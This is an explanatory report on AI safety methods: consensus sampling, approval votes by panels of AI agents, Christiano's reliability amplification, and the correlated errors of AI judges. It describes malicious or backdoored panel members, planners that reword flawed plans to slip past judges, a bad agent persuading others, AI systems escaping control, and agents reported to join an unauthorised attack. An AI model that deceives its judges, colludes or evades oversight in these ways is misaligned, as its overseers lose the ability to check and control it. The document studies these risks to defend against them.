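The guarantee requires the system to abstain sometimes. Let *Z* be the chance that a round ends with an accepted output. To calculate it, take the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that members give each output, then add these averages over all outputs. After *R* rounds, the chance that the system abstains is (1 − *Z*)^*R*. If more than half the members are safe, *Z* is at least Δ(*S*)/*s*. With two safe members out of three and an overlap Δ(*S*) of 0.2, the system therefore abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also makes the safety bound 4.4 times weaker. Without a safe majority, unsafe members may be able to force the system to abstain.

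Long texts are the hardest case. Suppose that two models' probabilities overlap by 99% on every fragment, and each model puts its remaining 1% on choices to which the other gives zero probability. Over 500 fragments, their overlap falls to 0.7%. The same kind of decay made voting on long sequences of moves so expensive for MAKER. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained by identical methods overlapped very little. A good model may adapt to the style of the text so far, which would slow the decay. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having large models supply short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the answer, but they have not shown that this works.

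Short, constrained answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula, overlap much more easily, and ordinary voting already works fairly well on them.

Kalai and colleagues' test with a real model avoids the problem of overlap. For 30 prompts, they used two ordinary copies of the image model Janus-Pro-7B and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a copy at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The two ordinary copies overlapped completely, and the third gave its own images a probability of 1, which made them easy to catch. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but provides little evidence about panels of different models.

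The method also needs the probability each member assigns to any given text. Developers who run models themselves can calculate this, but commercial services often reveal only part of it. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) tested a related rule that compares two models one fragment at a time and abstains if no fragment appears on both lists of likely continuations. With the model K2.6, the system still abstained when using a list of 20 fragments, because the provider had already removed the unlikely ones. A provider's settings can therefore affect how often such a system answers.

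### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes a variant called *Reliable Consensus Sampling* that always returns an output. It runs the same rounds but stores each rejected output. If all *R* rounds fail, it keeps the *s* stored outputs with the highest acceptance ratios, or all of them if there are fewer than *s*. It then adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities for each output it kept and returns the one with the highest total.

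The paper's bound on the risk adds a term to the original one, (1 − Z)^R × ρ, where ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The proof assumes that fewer than half the members are unsafe, and it treats the added term as negligible, which requires enough overlap or enough rounds to make the fallback very rare. If Z is 0.1%, a system with ten rounds uses the fallback 99% of the time, and the bound then offers almost no protection.

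The fallback can even select the unsafe output. For example, a system might have two identical safe members and a third that always produces the same harmful text, which the safe members would never write. With *s* and *R* both set to two, the original algorithm never returns the harmful text and abstains 25% of the time. The variant returns the harmful text 22% of the time. This happens whenever both rounds fail and at least one of them produced that text, because the third member's probability of 1 gives that text the highest total. With ten rounds, the variant would use the fallback in only about 1 in 1,000 cases.

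The paper tested both algorithms on simulated panels, with probabilities based on the outputs of three Qwen models. It reports that, on average, 77% of cases ended in a response from a safe member with the variant, compared with 13% with the other algorithm. But this measure counts an abstention as a failure. The table separates abstentions from responses by unsafe members, using rates implied by the published figures.

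| Simulated panel | Original: safe member | Original: unsafe member | Original: abstains | Variant: safe member | Variant: unsafe member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe members collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The variant is far more useful when the system has to answer, and a larger share of its responses comes from safe members. But it returned responses from unsafe members 1.6 to 2.2 times as often as the original did. If a person can take over when the system abstains, the original is safer.

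For commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable, the paper suggests, but does not test, having each member score every candidate output instead. The safety bound would not apply to this method, because it depends on how likely each member was to produce the output, which the member's score may not accurately reflect.

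## How could several AI systems approve a plan before it is carried out?

Two good plans for moving a database may not share a single line, but a competent reviewer would judge both safe to use. A panel of AI systems can therefore vote on whether each proposed plan is acceptable, instead of waiting for their own plans to match. This leaves two possible answers instead of an unlimited number of possible plans, so the arithmetic of majority voting applies again.

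In the earlier example, a plurality vote almost always picked a destructive plan that each member had a 20% chance of writing. Suppose instead that one member writes a plan, three others vote on it, and the system asks for a new plan whenever fewer than two approve. If each voter judges any plan correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, a majority approves a good plan with probability 97.2% and the bad one with probability 2.8%. The share of bad plans among those approved is

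0.2 × 0.028 / (0.2 × 0.028 + 0.8 × 0.972) = 0.7%.

Voting can help even if the voters are no better at judging plans than at writing them. Voters who are right only 60% of the time would lower the share of bad plans from 20% to 12%. But the voters' mistakes may not be independent, since a voter that would write a destructive plan itself will probably approve it too.

### Checking a proposal and asking for another

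*Think Before You Act* (2026) points out that AI agents often carry out an action, such as changing a record or making a booking, as soon as the model proposes it. The paper adds a gate that checks selected actions first, using fixed rules and a second model's judgement of the conversation. The gate doesn't choose actions itself. On a test set called Telecom, it raised the success rates of all eight agents tested.

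Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, use a vote instead of a single check. One model proposes an output, and *n* samples from a checking model each vote on it without conferring. If at least *k* approve, the system returns the output. Otherwise it draws a new one. Let *b* be the share of bad proposals, and let P_g and P_b be the chances that a good and a bad proposal get enough approvals. The share of bad outputs among those returned is

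bP_b / (bP_b + (1 − b)P_g).

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 attempts. Checkers approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers per answer, 15.6% of the returned answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. In the second test, a customer service bot revealed a password in 11 of 50 attempts (22%), and the checks cut this rate to 3.2%.

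Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals out of six, but their predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% follow from their formula only if three approvals were enough. With four, the formula gives 3.7% and 0.4%, so six checkers may be able to do better than the tests suggest.

Unlike self-consistency, this method can work when there are thousands of good outputs and none is common. It needs at least one good output that the checkers approve more often than any bad one. A developer can then make failures as rare as desired by using more checkers and a suitable threshold. But if the checkers approve a bad output most often, a stricter threshold will let through almost only that output.

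Watts and Sokol's more cautious estimate is that achieving a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as a single answer in the first test. They base this on at most 100 sampled responses, which are too few to support such a low failure rate. A type of bad response that never appeared in 100 samples could still make up about 3% of the model's output, and the checkers might readily approve it.

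### Why Christiano wanted agents to vote

In October 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval vote on actions as part of a larger plan for training powerful AI systems. The plan depended on *capability amplification*, his term for turning a weak policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) into a stronger one, typically by using it many times. Developers would then train a faster agent to imitate the combined system, and repeat the process.

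Combining agents raises the risk of failure when one bad decision can spoil the result. A system that makes ten decisions with ten separately drawn agents, each with a 1% chance of being bad, fails 9.6% of the time. Ten such systems combined in the same way fail 63% of the time. Christiano therefore wanted a second process, *reliability amplification*, to reduce the failure rate between rounds.

### Three agents and their proposals

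Suppose that a randomly drawn agent is good with probability 1 − ε and bad with probability ε. A bad agent may do anything, including trying to cause harm. Christiano's procedure for a single decision is:

1. Draw three agents and let them confer.
2. Have each agent propose an action.
3. Have each agent mark every proposal it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

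Existing software can run this kind of vote. *MALLM* (2025), a framework for experiments with groups of language models, includes a prompt that lists three agents' answers and asks each agent which ones it approves. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares approval voting with six other ways for agents to reach a decision, on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The comparison measures how well groups do on these tests, not whether they can stop a member that is trying to do harm.

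The outcome of Christiano's vote depends on how many of the three agents are bad.

| Bad agents | Probability | Probability if ε = 1% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)³ | 97.03% | Every proposal is good, so the vote picks a good one |
| One | 3ε(1 − ε)² | 2.94% | Depends on whether the good agents recognise the bad proposal |
| Two or three | 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ | 0.03% | The bad agents can win the vote |

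Christiano largely ignores the last row because its probability is of order ε², which is tiny when ε is small. With one bad agent, a random choice among the three proposals would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be ε. The vote has to do better than that. If *r* is the chance that the bad proposal wins against two good agents, the total failure rate is roughly

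3εr + 3ε².

He hoped that good agents would be better than chance at recognising each other, or at recognising good actions. If they are no better than chance, as in the earlier example of 99 good answers and one bad one, the vote can't help.

### A constant factor instead of a square

If two good agents can always agree on a good proposal, *r* is zero and the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε², the same as for an ordinary majority vote. Christiano called this the best case. He expected good agents to be imperfect judges, so he thought the failure rate would more likely fall by a constant factor. This is because *r* depends on how hard bad proposals are to recognise, and making bad agents rarer doesn't make that easier.

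Suppose every agent approves its own proposal, the bad agent approves nothing else, and each good agent independently judges the other two proposals with the accuracy in the first column. The vote always fails if two or more agents are bad.

| Accuracy of good agents | Chance that one bad agent wins | Failure rate if ε = 1% | Failure rate if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
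| 75% | 24% | 0.73% | 0.072% |
| 90% | 7.9% | 0.26% | 0.024% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.05% | 0.0023% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

At 90% accuracy, the vote divides the failure rate by about four whether ε is 1% or 0.1%. With perfect judgement, it divides the rate by 34 when ε is 1% and by more than 300 when ε is 0.1%.

When the good agents are right 60% of the time, the vote does worse than a random choice, even though they judge better than chance. This is because each good proposal can get outside support only from the other good agent, while the bad proposal can get it from both good agents. In this example, the good agents have to be right about 67% of the time before the vote beats a random choice. Christiano hoped that any real advantage in recognising good proposals would reduce failures, but it may not if the bad agent withholds its approval from the others' proposals.

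The size of this gain determines whether the larger plan makes the system more reliable. Suppose combining agents multiplies their failure rate by ten. With perfect judgement, a vote followed by a combination changes the failure rate from ε to about 30ε², which is lower if ε is below one in 30. The system then becomes both more capable and more reliable. With 90% accuracy, the vote divides the failure rate by only four, so each cycle makes the system less reliable.

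Repeating the vote could make up the difference. Three panels of three agents could each vote on an action, and the panels could then vote on the results, which would divide the failure rate by about 16. But this assumes that errors in the second vote are independent of errors in the first. If a bad proposal won the first vote because good agents could not see its flaw, they will probably miss it again.

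Votes also have a cost, because an agent that spends time on voting has less time for the task. Christiano put the trade-off as an inequality. Let a vote improve reliability by a factor R and reduce capability by Δ, and let a combination reduce reliability by a factor R′ and increase capability by Δ′. The plan works if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

With R = 4 and R′ = 10, each combination has to add more capability than about 1.7 votes remove. Christiano thought some method would probably meet this condition, but he was far from sure.

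### Keeping a panel together over many steps

A panel choosing a series of actions could vote again at each step. But an agent often chooses its first step as part of a longer plan, and the other agents may not know the rest of that plan.

Suppose three agents have to move a database. One proposes copying everything overnight and then switching over, another proposes running both databases side by side for a month, and the third proposes moving one department at a time. All three plans are good, and the panel picks the third agent's first step. Now only that agent has the information about why it chose this department and what has to happen next. The system therefore depends on that agent, because if it fails halfway through, the other two can't reliably continue its plan or detect that it has gone wrong.

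Christiano concluded that the agents need to develop a shared version of any private plan one of them would have used, so that any of them can continue it. It would also be enough for each pair to share a plan, if the third agent could judge between them when one later failed. MAKER avoided the problem on the Towers of Hanoi because the prompt gave every sample the same strategy and the current state of the puzzle.

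A shared plan also has to include what the agents have already done. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If a second agent takes over after the payment and starts again, it pays the invoice a second time. Instead, it has to keep the user's choice of invoice and send the receipt without paying again.

Experiments on handing over work suggest that writing a good shared plan is hard. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested six models on 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In another, eight agents played one round each, each passing the next a note of at most 300 characters. The eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did after four rounds.

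When agents relied on notes, they lost between 19% and 48% of the benefit of remembering earlier rounds, depending on the model. Most of this loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note and one round of play, so a rule that takes several rounds to work out could easily be lost. When the writers could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Giving each new agent the full record removed the loss altogether. The length of the notes mattered less, since a designer could state the rules of each world in 300 characters, and one of the weaker models reached the goal 95.8% of the time with such a note.

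A voting panel should therefore keep the full record and rewrite its shared plan from that record, instead of updating the last summary. But the plan can only contain what some agent has understood and written down. Liu's agents all tried to help their successors, so the experiment doesn't show how well a panel would cope with a member that wrote a misleading plan.

The full record can be a burden when the members differ in ability. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), one coding model took over from another partway through a repair. The study used a weaker and a stronger Claude model, and a weaker and a stronger GPT model. The second model always kept the edited files, but it did not always see the record of how the first model had worked.

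| Handover | Share of the quality gap recovered with the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger Claude | 47% | 64% |
| Weaker to stronger GPT | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker Claude | 50% | 28% |
| Stronger to weaker GPT | 79% | 53% |

Here 0% means the result was as good as the weaker model's work alone, and 100% means it was as good as the stronger model's. Removing the other model's records improved the strong models' results and worsened the weak models'. In a mixed panel, a plan that every member can follow may therefore still lower the best members' performance to the level of whoever wrote it. None of these experiments used voting, and a panel whose members had all seen every earlier step might lose less performance.

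### Equal ability and time to think

Christiano's scheme assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities. If two agents are as capable as ordinary people and the third is a malicious superintelligence, the third can probably persuade the others to approve almost anything.

A more capable bad agent can also do harm without getting its own proposal chosen. With ε = 1%, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the three agents is bad. Suppose the two good agents propose different designs for a payment system, and one design has an accidental flaw that neither can see. The bad agent can recognise the flaw and approve only that design. Good agents as capable as the bad one could counter this by favouring the better design, but these two can't because they don't see the flaw. The scheme might then raise the rate of subtle failures even while blocking obvious ones.

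If the agents confer, a bad agent could persuade the others. Watts and Sokol keep their checkers apart for a related reason, to prevent groupthink. But agents that never talk can't develop a shared plan, so for long tasks a developer may have to accept some of this risk.

Discussing and criticising each other's proposals also leaves Christiano's agents less time to think about their own. In ordinary redundant computing, three machines do three times the work, and each has as much time as it would have alone. Christiano did not know whether the lost time could be made up.

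### Inputs that make every copy fail

One reader of the proposal objected that voting depends on independent results, so combining three identical agents wouldn't be useful. Another pointed out that the vote would make failure more likely on a question where the agent usually fails.

Christiano replied that his definition rules such questions out. A good agent has to behave acceptably on every input, so ε is the chance of drawing a bad agent, not how often a good agent meets a question it can't handle. The second reader then asked where such failures would come from. If an agent's motives can go wrong at random, whatever the input, it seems odd that no particular input would reliably make them go wrong.

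That is a serious problem for copies of a language model, because they share all their weights. If a phrase makes every copy misbehave, a panel of three fails on it every time, however small ε is.

Christiano treated making these harmful inputs much harder to find as a separate problem, which he called *security amplification*. He suggested dividing an input into small pieces, so that no agent reads all of it, and having the agents vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to get the agents to produce the harmful phrase among themselves, which should be harder than sending it directly. Christiano later added that this method, known as *meta-execution*, can't work on its own.

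The two processes are meant to support each other. If an attacker can no longer trigger the harmful phrase reliably, the phrase will appear only occasionally and by chance, and voting can remove such failures. Without a working method to prevent reliable triggering, a vote among copies protects only against failures that don't depend on the input.

### Many AI systems watching each other

A later essay, *"Redundant" AI alignment*, asks whether many AI systems could stop one of their number after it has gone out of control. Each of *n* systems has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution, and each has some probability of turning against human interests. If *M* of the others join forces, they can stop any system whose capability is below

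a × M^(−c) × (the sum of their capabilities).

The number *c* measures how inefficiently the systems work together, from 0 for perfect cooperation to 1, at which extra systems add nothing. The number *a* is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, nine equally capable systems can stop one that is up to three times as capable as each of them. If *a* is 0.37, the essay's middle assumption, they can stop one only 1.1 times as capable.

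If the systems can't cooperate at all and *a* is 1, only the most capable one can escape, so the risk is the chance that this one goes bad. Adding more systems then doesn't reduce the risk, and raises it if more capable systems are more likely to go bad, because the most capable system in a larger group tends to be more capable.

The author tried a range of values for *a* and *c*, with each system having an average 5% chance of going bad. While the systems' capabilities were still fairly similar, the estimated risk of catastrophe was at most 15% with ten systems and at most 1% with 200, each with 95% confidence. After a long period in which each improvement multiplied a system's capability, the systems differed so much in capability that risks above 10% remained quite likely even with 200 systems. The author therefore recommends redundancy mainly for the early stages of superhuman AI.

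These figures depend on guesses about every quantity in the model, but the decline has the same cause as in Christiano's scheme, which also needs systems of similar ability. Approval in advance has one advantage over catching a system later, because if the software prevents any member from acting without the panel's consent, a bad member has to win votes or break the software. Being faster or stronger elsewhere doesn't help it.

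The essay's author acknowledges that its model also leaves out the possibility that several systems turn bad together and help each other. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in a security test had joined an unauthorised attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Bad conduct among copies therefore need not be rare or independent.

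## How well do panels of AI judges tell good plans from bad ones?

An approval vote can only block plans that its members recognise as bad. A member that assesses another model's output is acting as a *judge*, and it can mistakenly pass a bad plan (a *false approval*) or turn down a good one (a *false rejection*). The two mistakes have different consequences. Rejecting a good plan for moving a database wastes some time, while approving a bad one may destroy the data.

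In recent experiments, panels of AI judges have done little better than their best single judge, because different models tend to miss the same flaws. Most of these experiments tested judgements of answers, code or essays, so they are only indirect evidence about plans.

### How many approvals to require

In the earlier example, one proposed plan in five is bad, and three judges each wrongly approve 10% of bad plans and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. The middle columns below show the results if the judges err independently. The last two show the results if 5% of bad plans fool every judge, while each judge's overall error rate stays at 10%.

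| Approvals needed | Good plans rejected | Bad plans approved | Bad share of approved plans | Bad plans approved, with shared errors | Bad share of approved plans, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 6.4% | 19.2% | 4.6% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 5.0% | 1.7% |

If the judges' errors are independent, requiring all three to approve a plan is a good way to avoid disasters. This rule rejects 27% of good plans, but a system that can easily write another plan needs only 1.7 attempts per approval on average, compared with 1.3 under a majority vote.

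Shared errors remove this advantage. A majority of three approves the 5% of bad plans that fool everyone and, by the same calculation as for questions that fool every member, 0.8% of the rest. Its false approval rate is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%.

Requiring unanimity lowers the share of bad plans that get approved only to 5.0%, because some bad plans fool every judge. It also rejects far more good plans, so the share of approved plans that are bad rises from 1.5% to 1.7%.

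### Searching for a plan that passes

Redrawing plans at random until one passes doesn't change these shares, because each new plan comes from the same source and goes through the same test. With a majority vote and shared errors, 1.5% of approved plans are bad whether the system needed one draw or fifty.

Suppose a developer instead trains the planning model for approval, so that in each round every kind of plan becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the panel approves it. At first, ordinary bad plans almost vanish, and the share of bad plans falls from 20% to 1.3% after two rounds. But plans that fool every judge slowly become more common, because they always pass while good plans pass only 97.2% of the time. They make up about 5% of all plans after 50 rounds and 18% after 100. Real training is less regular, but it also tends to favour whatever the judges approve most reliably.

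A planner that revises its work after reading the judges' objections creates a similar risk, because it may leave the flaw in place and reword the plan so that the judges no longer notice it.

The danger is smaller if an exact program does the checking. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) trains a model using results from VAL, a program that tests whether a plan written in a formal language works. Most earlier systems used VAL only to filter or repair finished plans. Training a model to pass VAL's tests makes its plans valid according to the formal description, but the model can exploit any mistake in that description.

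### Adding up approvals from several verifiers

*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) tested something close to an approval vote on plans, but its judges assessed answers and code. One model wrote 16 candidate answers to each question. Several other models, called *aspect verifiers*, each checked one aspect of every candidate, such as its logic or arithmetic, and answered true or false. The system returned the candidate with the most approvals.

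The researchers tried eight writing models on four tests: competition mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming. For each test, they used 64 to 100 labelled questions to choose the most useful set of verifiers. Out of 32 combinations of model and test, this method beat self-consistency in 25, tied in one and lost in six. Its average lead was 3.6 percentage points.

Weak writers gained the most. Mistral-7B's programming score rose from 46% with self-consistency to 59% with the verifiers. GPT-4o, the strongest writer, never did better with the verifiers, scoring 76.3% with them and 77.3% without in mathematics, and 92% and 95% in programming. But Lifshitz and colleagues report that weak verifiers can improve a stronger writer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained on all four tests. The science and programming tests had only 100 questions each, so differences of a few points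 there could be due to chance.

When judges have different jobs, one can approve a wrong answer because the error falls outside what it was told to check. In one example, five verifiers assessed a wrong mathematical solution, and three found the mistake. A fourth missed it and had answered without working through the steps. The fifth had to check only unit conversions, and since the problem contained no units, it found nothing wrong and approved the solution.

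A judge's approval means only that it found no fault of the kind it was looking for. If one judge checks a database plan for cost, another for speed and a third for whether the operator can undo each step, the first two may outvote the third and approve a plan whose danger only the third could detect. With specialised judges, it makes more sense to let any one of them block the plan, at least for serious faults.

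The plan with the most approvals may not be safe enough to carry out. If all 16 candidates are wrong, the method still returns one of them. A system that acts on its plans therefore needs to require a minimum number of approvals and be able to do nothing if no plan reaches it.

### Juries that barely beat one judge

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models, of up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of whether answers to mathematics, science and reasoning questions were right. The judges could see the correct answer, which makes the task easier than judging a plan. Each configuration made 64,824 judgements.

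Laddha and colleagues formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Phi-4. The gain of 0.06 percentage points is smaller than the test's standard error of about 0.12 points. If the three members had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time. All ten juries scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, so the choice of members made little difference.

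In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for more varied errors by using a different kind of judge. A *decision model* gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges made 5,003 assessments of chemistry answers, chatbot replies, essays and dialogue, but assessed no plans.

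The two kinds of judge still made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three language models' verdicts on 84 errors about which Jev was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of cases, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated Jev's errors in 94.8% of cases.

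Some of these "errors" may reflect doubtful labels. On items that several people had rated, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked unwritten rules that the human raters followed. Neither explanation would help an operator much, because a panel that lacks an organisation's unwritten rules will approve plans that break them.

Juries did no better here than in the small-model study. A typical jury did not significantly beat the most accurate single judge in any condition. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated systems in which a decision model handled the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. These systems mainly saved money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. With the inexpensive language models, accuracy never rose more than 2.7 percentage points above the best single judge, even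 when the researchers used the correct answers to set the confidence threshold.

The essays were an exception to the shared errors. The Decider matched the human score 51.0% of the time, about as often as the human raters matched each other, while the three language models did so between 14% and 30% of the time. One judge can evidently be right where the others are wrong, though nobody has explained why that happened here. A majority vote would waste that advantage, because the three language models could outvote the Decider.

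Mixing models is also less effective if they all receive the same instructions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that combining model families under one shared prompt did not by itself make their errors independent. It also found that the judge MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped. A panel should therefore compare two plans in both orders or judge each plan separately.

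Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. That is a smaller loss than with Kohli's nine judges, but the correlation was higher among the most accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared errors, and choosing the voting method before applying it to new cases.

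### From answers to plans

A plan is harder to judge than an answer because its quality depends on what happens when someone carries it out. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) comes closer to this situation because its judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and measures which does better.

After correcting for chance agreement, judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real results. Sixteen votes from one judge were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes, and panels that mixed models or prompts did no better than panels that didn't. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that AI judges can share a convincing idea of what should work that has little to do with what actually works. An operator who saw 14 of 16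 judges approve a change could easily mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

The earlier experiments on checking before acting don't settle how well panels judge plans. *Think Before You Act* used a single model as its checker, and Watts and Sokol's panel judged mathematical answers and chat replies.

Researchers can test panels directly on plans using formal planning. They describe a task's starting situation, goal and available actions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and effects. In a delivery task, a truck can load a package only if both are in the same place. The plan "drive to London, load the package, unload it" fails at the second step if the package is in Paris.

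VAL can check such a plan exactly. It tests whether every action's preconditions hold when the action happens and whether the final state meets the goal, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains. If a precondition fails, VAL identifies the first action that cannot happen.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) ran every plan its models wrote through VAL, an exact program, and discarded the ones that failed. Because VAL did the judging, the results show how well models write plans but don't show how often a panel of language models would approve an invalid one.

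The same validator could supply the answer key for such a test. Researchers could give the judges a mix of valid and invalid plans and count false approvals, false rejections, and invalid plans that every judge approves. The test would need many invalid plans. If only 60 of 300 random plans were invalid and the panel rejected all 60, its false approval rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### Why judges should vote before seeing other votes

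A judge that sees earlier votes may copy them. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of plans, and their errors are independent. If the second and third judges instead each copy the first judge's vote half the time, the majority's error rate rises from 2.8% to 8.2%. Each judge is still wrong on 10% of plans, so testing each judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

AI agents tend to follow a majority. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) examines groups of agents choosing between two options with no right answer. According to the preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), each agent started with a random opinion. The program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the other agents' current opinions and prompted it to choose again.

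Let *m* be the share of agents favouring option A minus the share favouring option B. For nearly all the models, the probability that the chosen agent picked A closely followed the formula

1 / (1 + e^(−2βm)).

The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At zero, an agent ignores the others and chooses at random. De Marzo and colleagues use a value of 3.75 to reproduce how quickly GPT-4 Turbo agents reach agreement. At that value, if the group favors A by 60–40, the next agent chooses A 82% of the time. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The force generally weakened in large groups, but most voting panels are small.

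Following the majority is reasonable when neither option is better, so this experiment doesn't show that agents adopt the majority's mistakes. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested whether they do in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, using simple visual questions, such as which of two colours matches a third. The models answered correctly on their own, but they became more likely to answer wrongly when the prompt included a list of wrong answers attributed to other participants. When the list was long enough, some models gave the wrong answer almost every time.

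Models conformed more on harder questions, which matters because operators most need independent opinions on difficult plans. Models that did better on the questions did not reliably conform less. Most models also conformed more when they believed their replies would be public. Dissent among the listed answers reduced conformity, which fell markedly when a fifth of the answers were correct and almost disappeared when half were. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so a judge that first examines a plan in detail might conform less.

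Letting the judges debate doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *SLMJURY*, three judges gave separate verdicts and then criticised each other's for up to five rounds. The best debate, between copies of one model, reached 87.04%, 0.77 points below that model working alone. The best debate between different models was 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest a confident wrong verdict can persuade a judge that was originally right. They tested only one form of debate, with verdicts of correct or incorrect. Judges discussing a complicated plan might have more useful information to exchange.

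Early votes can also have lasting effects in bigger groups. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, the results became extreme and unpredictable, and matched the songs' own appeal less closely. The agents were generally more prone to this than people and less able to recover from it.

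A panel member trying to do harm could exploit the same tendency. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes simulations in which a few agents stubbornly supported a harmful position until the rest adopted it. The others kept that position even after the researchers removed the stubborn agents.

An operator can avoid most of this by collecting every judge's vote and reasons privately before sharing any of them. If the judges then discuss the plan, the operator should keep the first votes and be suspicious if the judges suddenly all agree. Even Christiano's agents, which have to confer, could cast their approvals in private. Private voting only stops errors from spreading between judges, so it doesn't help with errors they already share, as the juries in *SLMJURY* showed.

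### Checks that fail in different ways

Since judges tend to miss the same flaws, a weaker check of another kind can be more useful than another judge. In the earlier example with shared errors, three judges approve 5.8% of bad plans by majority vote, and adding two more judges would lower this only to 5.1%. Suppose the operator instead tries each approved plan on a copy of the database. Suppose also that this test misses 30% of bad plans, three times as many as any one judge, but that its errors are independent of the judges' errors. The false approval rate then falls to 1.7%.

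| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of AI judges | Flaws that are visible in the written plan | Misunderstandings that the judges share |
| Formal validator | Impossible steps, broken rules, an unmet goal | Anything the formal description leaves out or gets wrong |
| Simulation or trial run | Effects that nobody predicted | Differences between the copy and the real system |
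| Checking sources | False claims about files, permissions or backups | Errors in the sources themselves |
| Human review | A goal that is wrong or harmful | Details, especially when the reviewer is rushed |

These checks are not independent if the same model prepares them all. A false assumption that a backup exists may then lead to a plan that relies on the backup, a test that takes it for granted and a review that praises it. Checking the storage system for the backup would expose the mistake immediately, whereas more voting would not.

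If a language model writes the problem description incorrectly, a formal validator will give an exact verdict on the wrong problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check agents' behaviour, reports that models usually write the planning language PDDL with correct syntax, but that only 24.8% to 34.2% of their descriptions had the right meaning on one test, Planetarium.

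*VeriPlan* (2025) deals with part of this by asking the user to confirm the rules and how strictly each one applies. A *model checker*, a program that examines every state a plan passes through, then reports any broken rules to the user and the planning model. The user still has to think of the rules that matter. If nobody writes that the old database must be kept until the copy passes its tests, the checker will allow a plan that deletes the old database first.

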